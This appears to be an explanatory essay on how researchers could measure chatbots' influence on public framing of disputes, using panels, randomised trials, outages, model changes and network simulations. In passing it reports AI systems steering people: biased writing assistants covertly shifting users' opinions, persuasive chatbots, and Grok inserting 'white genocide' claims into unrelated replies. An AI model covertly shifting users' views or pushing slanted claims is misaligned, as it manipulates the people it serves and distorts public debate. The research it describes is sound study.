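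Even a panel that size measures only how often people invent the framing. One person's joke about litter could inspire 12 letters if enough people repeated it. The researcher therefore also needs to know how often rare human ideas spread. The panel can help, because some framings will have come from only one or two of its members and never from the model. Across 40 new products, the researcher might collect 80 of these and 80 that only the model produced. If 16 of the model's framings and 10 of the panel's later appeared in letters, the model's would have appeared more often, but chance could easily produce a gap that small. If chatbots had no influence, we would expect the panel's framings to appear more often, since at least one person had already thought of each, so this comparison may understate the chatbots' effect.

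The comparison depends on recognising a framing when it appears in different words. If a panel member wrote that the earbuds "leave bits of me lying around" and the coder missed the connection to litter, the coder would wrongly count the framing as the model's alone. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) measured agreement on seven framings in news coverage with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two human coders scored between 0.39 and 0.74 in their first round and between 0.71 and 0.94 in their second. A Llama model given no examples scored between 0.24 and 0.75 against one researcher's final labels. The comparison should therefore be made by two trained people who don't know which answers came from the model.

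The panel's members may also have used chatbots for years. If those chatbots had already taught people to think about recording devices in terms of consent, the panel would mention consent and the researcher would discard that framing. The design can therefore detect only influence that began after the panel met.

Timing is also difficult, because the panel has to meet before people hear about the earbuds, while the researcher can run an open-weight model at any point. Even with simple factual questions, Suzgun and colleagues found it too hard to test people and models on the same day's news in real time, so they couldn't include human readers in their study.

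### The answers people actually see

Closed-book answers from a downloaded model are the clearest comparison with the panel, but few letter writers will have read them. Suppose litter appears in 15 percent of the closed-book model's answers but only 0.5 percent of answers from a popular chatbot with search. If 100,000 people ask that chatbot about the earbuds, about 500 will see the litter framing, not the 15,000 implied by the closed-book figure.

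Testing the popular chatbot instead would show what people saw, but any framing in its answers could have come from that day's coverage. The researcher therefore needs both closed-book answers, which can show that a model produces the litter framing without any coverage, and saved answers from the popular chatbot, which can show how many people might have received it. The two are easier to connect if they come from the same model with search turned on and off, which some companies' developer tools allow, but a model used this way lacks the firm date limit of a downloaded file.

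Search may leave little of the framing a model would give without it. When Suzgun and colleagues classified the errors in 12,600 answers, they found only 123 in which a model had overridden the evidence it retrieved with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. But those questions had one correct answer, and a question about what is wrong with the earbuds leaves a model more freedom to add an idea that none of the retrieved articles contains. The researcher could measure how often this happens by asking the same question on launch day with search on and with search off, then checking the cited articles for any framing that appears in both sets of answers.

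## Which experiments can separate chatbot influence from shared sources?

A researcher who compares the model with a panel must still guess what the letter writers would have said without chatbots. An experiment can measure this directly by randomly assigning which framing each person gets from the chatbot, then comparing what the groups say afterwards.

### Why random assignment works

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about the earbuds, and it randomly gives each person one of two accurate answers, presenting the dispute as one about either consent or access for deaf people. Some of them have already read the rights group's report, but because the answers are assigned at random, each group should contain about the same share of those readers. If 46 percent of the consent group and 38 percent of the access group later describe the dispute in terms of consent, the report is very unlikely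 to explain the eight-point gap.

The groups won't match exactly. If 30 percent of all participants had read the report, the shares in two groups of 500 would typically differ by about three points. The standard error of the result already allows for such chance differences in exposure to every source, including radio programmes and newsletters the researcher has never heard of.

In the earlier regression example, news coverage $S$ drove both the chatbots' framing and the public's, which produced a false coefficient of 1/2. Now let $Z$ be 1 if the coin assigns someone the consent answer and 0 if it assigns the access answer, and let $\theta$ be the chatbot's true influence:

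$$P=\theta Z+S+e_P.$$

Because $Z$ is independent of $S$, regressing $P$ on $Z$ alone gives $\theta$ on average, so the researcher doesn't need a record of the coverage. Shared sources still make people's answers vary, which means the researcher needs a larger sample, but they no longer bias the result.

Comparing consent with access doesn't show what people would have said if they had never used a chatbot. Random assignment also doesn't prevent participants from pasting in chatbot text, so they should describe the dispute later and without the chatbot's help, as participants did with their descriptions in the picture-guessing experiment on word choice.

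### Writing assistants with a built-in opinion

In an early experiment, more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the information scientist Maurice Jakesch had biased for or against social media. As Waldron (2023) reported in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it. Those paragraphs include any text they accepted from the assistant, but they were also significantly more likely to say that they held the assistant's opinion themselves.

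Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some received pro-testing suggestions of about 24 words, which they could accept with the tab key. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested view than those of people who wrote alone.

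A third group read a list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote without its help. The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions. A newspaper could have supplied the same arguments, but if people respond more strongly to arguments that appear while they write, a chatbot may influence even someone who would have come across its ideas elsewhere.

Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested words, so seeing the suggestions may have been enough. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the people who rejected the suggestions weren't randomly selected and may have differed from the control group before they started writing.

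The other experiment reduced this problem by recording opinions weeks beforehand. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms or voting rights for felons. Those who had a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group didn't move. Roughly three-quarters of those who received AI suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

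These experiments mostly measured opinions, although the assistant's suggestions also contained framings. When one participant began a sentence about the death penalty with "In my view", the assistant completed it by claiming that executions violate the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. That frames the issue as one of constitutional rights, whereas another opponent of executions might have stressed wrongful convictions. Researchers could test for influence on framing by asking participants a week later to explain the issue aloud and counting how many mention the constitution. Dolan notes that the experiments measured only short-term effects.

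### Chatbots that argue about defence spending

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could change people's policy choices through framing alone. The researchers randomly assigned Americans to discuss defence spending with a chatbot that favoured an increase, one that favoured a decrease, or a neutral one. Participants rated their preferred level of spending from 1 to 8 before and after the conversation.

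| Chatbot | Participants | Average change in preferred spending |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured an increase | 115 | +0.18 |
| Neutral | 122 | −0.25 |
| Favoured a decrease | 99 | −0.44 |

The gap of 0.43 points between the increase chatbot and the neutral one is statistically significant, but the gap between the decrease chatbot and the neutral one isn't. Without a control group, a researcher might have attributed the whole fall of 0.44 points to the decrease chatbot, although a fall more than half as large also occurred with the neutral chatbot.

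The experiment shows that a chatbot can persuade people, but it doesn't isolate the effect of framing. Wise and colleagues instructed both biased chatbots to "persuasively convince" the user and to appeal to fiscal conservatism, so the chatbots used similar values to recommend opposite policies. A test of framing would vary the values or problems that the chatbot emphasised, without having it recommend anything.

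Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people hardened their views after talking to a chatbot that opposed them. Comparison with the neutral group gives little support for this. Twelve of 35 conservatives favoured higher spending after talking to the decrease chatbot, compared with 9 of 35 after the neutral one. Among liberals, 11 percent favoured lower spending after the increase chatbot, compared with 13 percent after the neutral one.

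Dropouts are another weakness. Of the 514 people recruited, 178 had a connection problem, exchanged fewer than six messages or didn't finish the survey. If a persuasive chatbot drove away people who disagreed with it, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

### Ordinary summaries of historical events

Researchers had instructed most of these chatbots to take a side. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to everyday use. It randomly assigned 1,912 people to read summaries from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o about two events in American history, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. For some of the GPT-4o summaries, the researchers simply asked the model to write as a historian and teacher. For others, they gave it liberal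 or conservative opinions to adopt.

All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
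| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The comparison with Wikipedia is especially useful because chatbots and the public share Wikipedia as a source. If GPT-4o's default summary had simply passed on Wikipedia's framing, people who read the summary and people who read Wikipedia should have given similar answers. Their answers differed, which shows that GPT-4o's way of telling the story had an effect beyond that of Wikipedia's.

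The default effect is small. A randomly chosen reader of the GPT-4o summary would have about a 54 percent chance of being more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of the Wikipedia summary. When Shu and colleagues split readers into liberals, moderates and conservatives, the default effect wasn't significant in any group. The liberal summaries moved all three groups, while the conservative ones significantly moved only conservatives.

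Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o framed a wide range of similar events in a liberal way by default, but they tested readers' reactions to only two. Participants also answered right after reading. A shift of a tenth of a point may fade, or it may grow as people read hundreds of similar summaries. This experiment too measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether readers would have described a new strike differently in their own words.

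### Randomising the news

Experiments on individuals can't show what happens when people talk to one another. Two studies addressed this by randomising what entered a whole information system.

Newspapers usually write about a subject in response to events that also get the public talking. King (2018) added in a lecture on his research that news outlets compete for readers, so they have a reason to cover whatever people already want to discuss. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, removed both problems by controlling the timing. They recruited 48 mostly small outlets and had groups of them publish articles on agreed subjects, on dates that the researchers chose at random.

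Suppose a group of outlets agrees to write about water policy, and a coin toss decides whether they publish in the first or second week of March. A drought might happen in either week, but over many experiments, droughts will be about as common in the weeks the coin selects as in the others. If people talk more about water in the selected weeks, the articles are the likely cause.

The articles increased Twitter discussion of the broad policy area by about 62.7 percent of a normal day's volume, or 13,166 extra posts over the week. These figures imply a normal volume of roughly 21,000 posts a day, so the increase over the whole week was about 9 percent. The total would also include a reply to a friend's post about water from someone who never saw the articles. Randomly assigning weeks therefore captures the spread from person to person that an experiment on isolated individuals would miss.

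### Randomising Wikipedia

Wikipedia poses much the same problem as chatbots, since it reflects what scientists write and scientists also read it. In *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) first found a correlation between its content and the scientific literature across thousands of articles, but this alone couldn't show whether Wikipedia had influenced scientists.

Thompson and Hanley then ran a randomised trial, using chance to decide which new science articles to upload to Wikipedia and which to hold back. Chemists could already read about both sets of topics in journals and textbooks. The ideas in the uploaded articles went on to appear more often in the scientific literature than those in the articles held back. The uploaded articles received an average of 4,400 views a month, according to MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where Thompson works.

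This experiment is close to the one needed to test chatbot influence. The researchers tracked what people wrote in public, and the method worked even though readers had other ways to learn the same things. Because scientific papers are public and dated, the researchers could measure the result without asking anyone what had influenced them. Newspaper letters are also public and dated.

### The same experiment with a chatbot

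A chatbot company could adapt these designs. For each of several hundred disputes, outside reviewers would agree on two equally accurate framings. A coin toss would decide which one the chatbot emphasised in the first week, and the chatbot would switch to the other in the second. Researchers who didn't know the order would then count both framings in letters, social media posts and radio calls. If the consent framing became more common in the weeks when the chatbot emphasised it, a shared source would be a poor explanation, because no newspaper could have known the result of the coin toss.

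A drawback of switching between weeks is that someone who adopts the consent framing in the first week may keep using it in the second, which would make the chatbot look less influential than it is. The researchers could leave a gap between the two weeks, but the framing might outlast the gap.

The company could randomise users or regions instead. Randomising users is easy for the company, but participants would have to share their later writing, and people in the two groups may talk to each other. Randomising regions keeps most friends and neighbours in the same group, though a columnist in one region may have readers in every region.

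Consent is the hardest problem, because users can agree to take part but the people who read their letters can't. Two accurate framings can also have different political effects. If a parliament were about to vote on banning the earbuds, a week of answers about bystanders' rights might help the ban pass. Researchers would therefore have to exclude disputes close to a vote or election, where influence matters most.

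In the writing-assistant experiments, warning participants about the assistant's bias beforehand didn't reduce its effect, so researchers might be able to obtain informed consent without spoiling the result. Telling participants afterwards didn't reduce it either, so an ethics committee couldn't rely on a debriefing to undo the experiment's influence.

A less intrusive option is to use the random variation already present in chatbots' wording, so the company wouldn't need to alter any answers. Researchers with the company's logs could compare users who asked an identical question but happened to receive different framings. The framings would be randomly assigned only if everything else that shapes the answer was the same, including the model, its instructions, the search results and any stored information about the user. Researchers would still need users' permission to connect private conversations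 with what those users later published.

### Outages and bans

When researchers can't randomise, they look for events that expose some people and not others almost at random. King gave the example of a new television tower that reaches most houses in an area but not those behind a hill. Another was the gradual arrival of Fox News, which some towns received before others. Either comparison is fair only if the people with and without access would have behaved alike had their access been the same.

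Chatbot outages are sudden and usually unrelated to the issues people are discussing. But a six-hour outage removes less than 4 percent of a week's access, and users can turn to a rival chatbot or wait. People also remember a framing after the chatbot that gave it to them goes offline. An outage is better suited to detecting pasted text, which should decline almost immediately. If letters about "bystander consent" stop arriving during an outage and resume afterwards, their senders were probably copying answers or asking for help with each letter. If the phrase keeps appearing at the same rate, either the writers have taken it up or it came from somewhere else.

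A longer interruption occurred in Italy. The country's data protection authority moved against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked access there for about four weeks. Italy is a convenient case because most public text in Italian comes from people the ban affected. A researcher could compare how Italian and Spanish newspapers framed the same disputes before, during and after the ban.

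However, the ban affected only one country, so anything else that happened in Italy that month could distort the comparison. Italians could also get around the ban with software that disguised their location. The authority's complaints concerned personal data, and the ban made headlines. That news could have led Italian newspapers to use privacy framings more often in April 2023, even as Italians' access to ChatGPT fell.

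Companies sometimes withdraw a single feature instead. LinkedIn had a tool that rewrote users' posts with AI for more than two years before discontinuing it in 2026. Comparing posts from before and after the removal could show how much the tool had changed the posts themselves, although users could still paste their drafts into another chatbot.

### Model changes

A sudden change of model can be more informative than a ban because it affects many disputes at once, and by different amounts. Suppose a company replaces its chatbot overnight, and the share of answers that emphasise consent falls from 70 to 30 percent for doorbell cameras but stays at 50 percent for camera glasses. If chatbots influence the public, emphasis on consent should become less common in letters about doorbells relative to letters about glasses. With 100 disputes, the researcher could test whether larger changes in the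 answers led to larger changes in the letters.

This method requires saved answers from both models. It works best when few people notice the change and the change is unrelated to the news. The unexplained falls in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit would be good candidates if researchers had stored enough answers to show which framings disappeared along with the citations.

News events can also change what people ask. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, compared conversations just before and after the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election for Donald Trump. American users' political messages became more opinionated, emotional and ideologically extreme, but messages from users in other countries didn't. If a company had replaced its model that day, the answers might have changed because of the new questions rather than the new model. Researchers can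 check for this by asking the old and new models the same questions.

### Grok and "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. This seemed an ideal natural experiment, because the change came without warning and the users hadn't asked about South Africa.

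Grok's replies on X are also public, so researchers can see what it said and when. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of these exchanges, consists largely of political and social disputes, which users often ask Grok to settle. The replies can reach many people on X who never asked Grok anything.

But newspapers and broadcasters reported on Grok's replies within a day or so, and those reports became a new common source. Someone who wrote about "white genocide" on 16 May might have learned the phrase from Grok, from a news story about Grok, or from a friend joking about the news story. A count of the phrase would rise in all three cases. Many people who repeated the phrase were mocking the claim, so the researcher would also have to separate people who used the framing from people who only mentioned it.

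In one sense, the news coverage was part of Grok's influence, since reporters wouldn't have written those stories without its replies. But the coverage doesn't show that Grok persuaded anyone. To find out whether it did, a researcher would have to focus on the hours before the first reports and on people who had seen a reply.

South Africa was also already in the news. Two days earlier, a group of white South Africans had arrived in the United States as refugees. A week later, at the White House, Trump confronted South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, about the alleged killings. Even if Grok had never mentioned the claim, people would probably have discussed it more that month.

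A less conspicuous instruction gives clearer evidence about the source of a chatbot's slant. xAI began publishing Grok's instructions after the incident. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used those instructions to recreate X's "Explain this post" feature. They asked Grok to explain 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them, five times each. Another AI model then classified the resulting 1,170 claims. Grok's claims agreed with the anti-abortion posts an estimated 24 percentage points more often than with the posts supporting abortion rights.

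Tsirtsis and colleagues repeated the test, removing each of Grok's four guidelines in turn. Without the one about "challenging mainstream narratives", neither the tendency to support anti-abortion posts nor a smaller tendency to contradict the other side was statistically significant. Because the posts stayed the same, the guideline is the likely cause of the slant. But the test involved no readers, so it doesn't show whether Grok's answers changed anyone's mind.

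### From individuals to the public

In most of the individual experiments, everyone in the treatment group saw the chatbot's text. In a real dispute, most people never ask a chatbot about it. Suppose 10 percent of the public receive the consent framing from a chatbot, and 5 in every 100 of them adopt it as a result. The direct shift in the whole public is

$$0.10\times 0.05=0.005,$$

or half a percentage point.

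A researcher who surveyed 1,000 people before the launch and another 1,000 afterwards would almost certainly miss this. If about half the public use the framing, the difference between the two surveys has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{1000}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{1000}}\approx0.022,$$

or 2.2 points, more than four times the shift. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting half a point, each survey would need roughly 157,000 people. So a survey that finds no change doesn't show that chatbots had no influence. If it finds a jump of ten points, direct influence from chatbots could explain only a small part of it under these assumptions.

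The design that switches framings between weeks could do better, because it compares each dispute with itself across weeks and combines the results from many disputes. If the difference between a dispute's two weeks varied by about 3 points for unrelated reasons, an experiment with around 280 disputes would have the same chance of detecting a half-point shift.

Even 10 percent may be too high an estimate of exposure. Zu analysed 4.30 million conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9 percent of them. Most of the political requests were practical, such as explaining a rule, drafting text or working through an official document. The conversations came from public collections and don't represent all users, so the true share could be higher or lower.

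Suppose that 30 percent of adults use a chatbot and each has 30 conversations a month. At Zu's rate, slightly more than one of each user's conversations would be political. If those political conversations were spread evenly over 20 disputes, fewer than 2 percent of adults would discuss any given dispute with a chatbot that month. The direct shift would then be less than a tenth of a point.

This calculation leaves out people who see AI text without opening a chatbot, for example above Google's search results or in Grok's replies on X. Exposure is also uneven. If the 2 percent included most of the country's columnists, the direct shift would be just as small, but many more people would read what they wrote.

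### Spillover to people who don't use chatbots

Economists and statisticians use "spillover" for effects on people who didn't receive the treatment. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated how spillover might happen when people use AI to edit their social media posts. They first gave posts on disputed topics to nine language models and told them to improve the writing but keep its meaning. The edits still tended to shift the opinions expressed. Google's Gemma, for example, shifted opinions in favour of feminism and against atheism. Models from other companies produced similar shifts, possibly because they had learned from much of the same internet text.

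In the simulation, each person repeatedly updates their opinion. The new opinion is a weighted average of the person's original opinion, which has weight $\lambda$, and the opinions in other people's posts, which have weight $1-\lambda$. In the simplest version, AI edits every post. The edited post keeps a share $m$ of the writer's opinion and takes the rest from the opinion that the AI favours. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the long-run shift in average opinion equals the shift from editing everyone's original opinion once, multiplied by

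$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)}.$$

Whether small edits add up depends heavily on how much weight people give their original opinions. Suppose $m$ is 0.9, so each edit keeps 90 percent of the writer's opinion. If people give their original opinion a weight of 0.1, the network multiplies the shift by about 4.7. With a weight of 0.3 the factor is 1.9, and with a weight of 0.6 it is 0.6, so the network reduces the shift.

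Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated about 80,000 users, linked by real follower connections from Twitter. When Gemma edited the posts of 60 percent of them, the long-run shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The model's edits were also real, but the users' opinions and reactions were simulated. The simulation assumed that people take an edited post at face value, and it drew their stubbornness from a range the researchers chose.

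The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) announced the research as evidence that AI tools can "subtly steer public opinion". The researchers had presented it at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. The research shows how such steering could happen, but it did not involve an actual public.

An experiment could measure spillover by varying the share of chatbot users in each town who receive a framing. Suppose that no users in some towns get the consent framing, while a randomly chosen half get it in others. The table shows the share of users who later write about consent.

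| | Users who got the framing | Users who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Towns where half the users got it | 38% | 33% |
| Towns where no users got it | | 30% |

A researcher who looked only at the towns in the top row would report an effect of 5 points. The towns in the bottom row show that the framing also reached 3 percent of the users who hadn't received it from the chatbot, presumably through their neighbours. The full effect on users who had received it from the chatbot was 8 points. To learn whether the framing also reached people who never use chatbots, the researcher would have to count them too.
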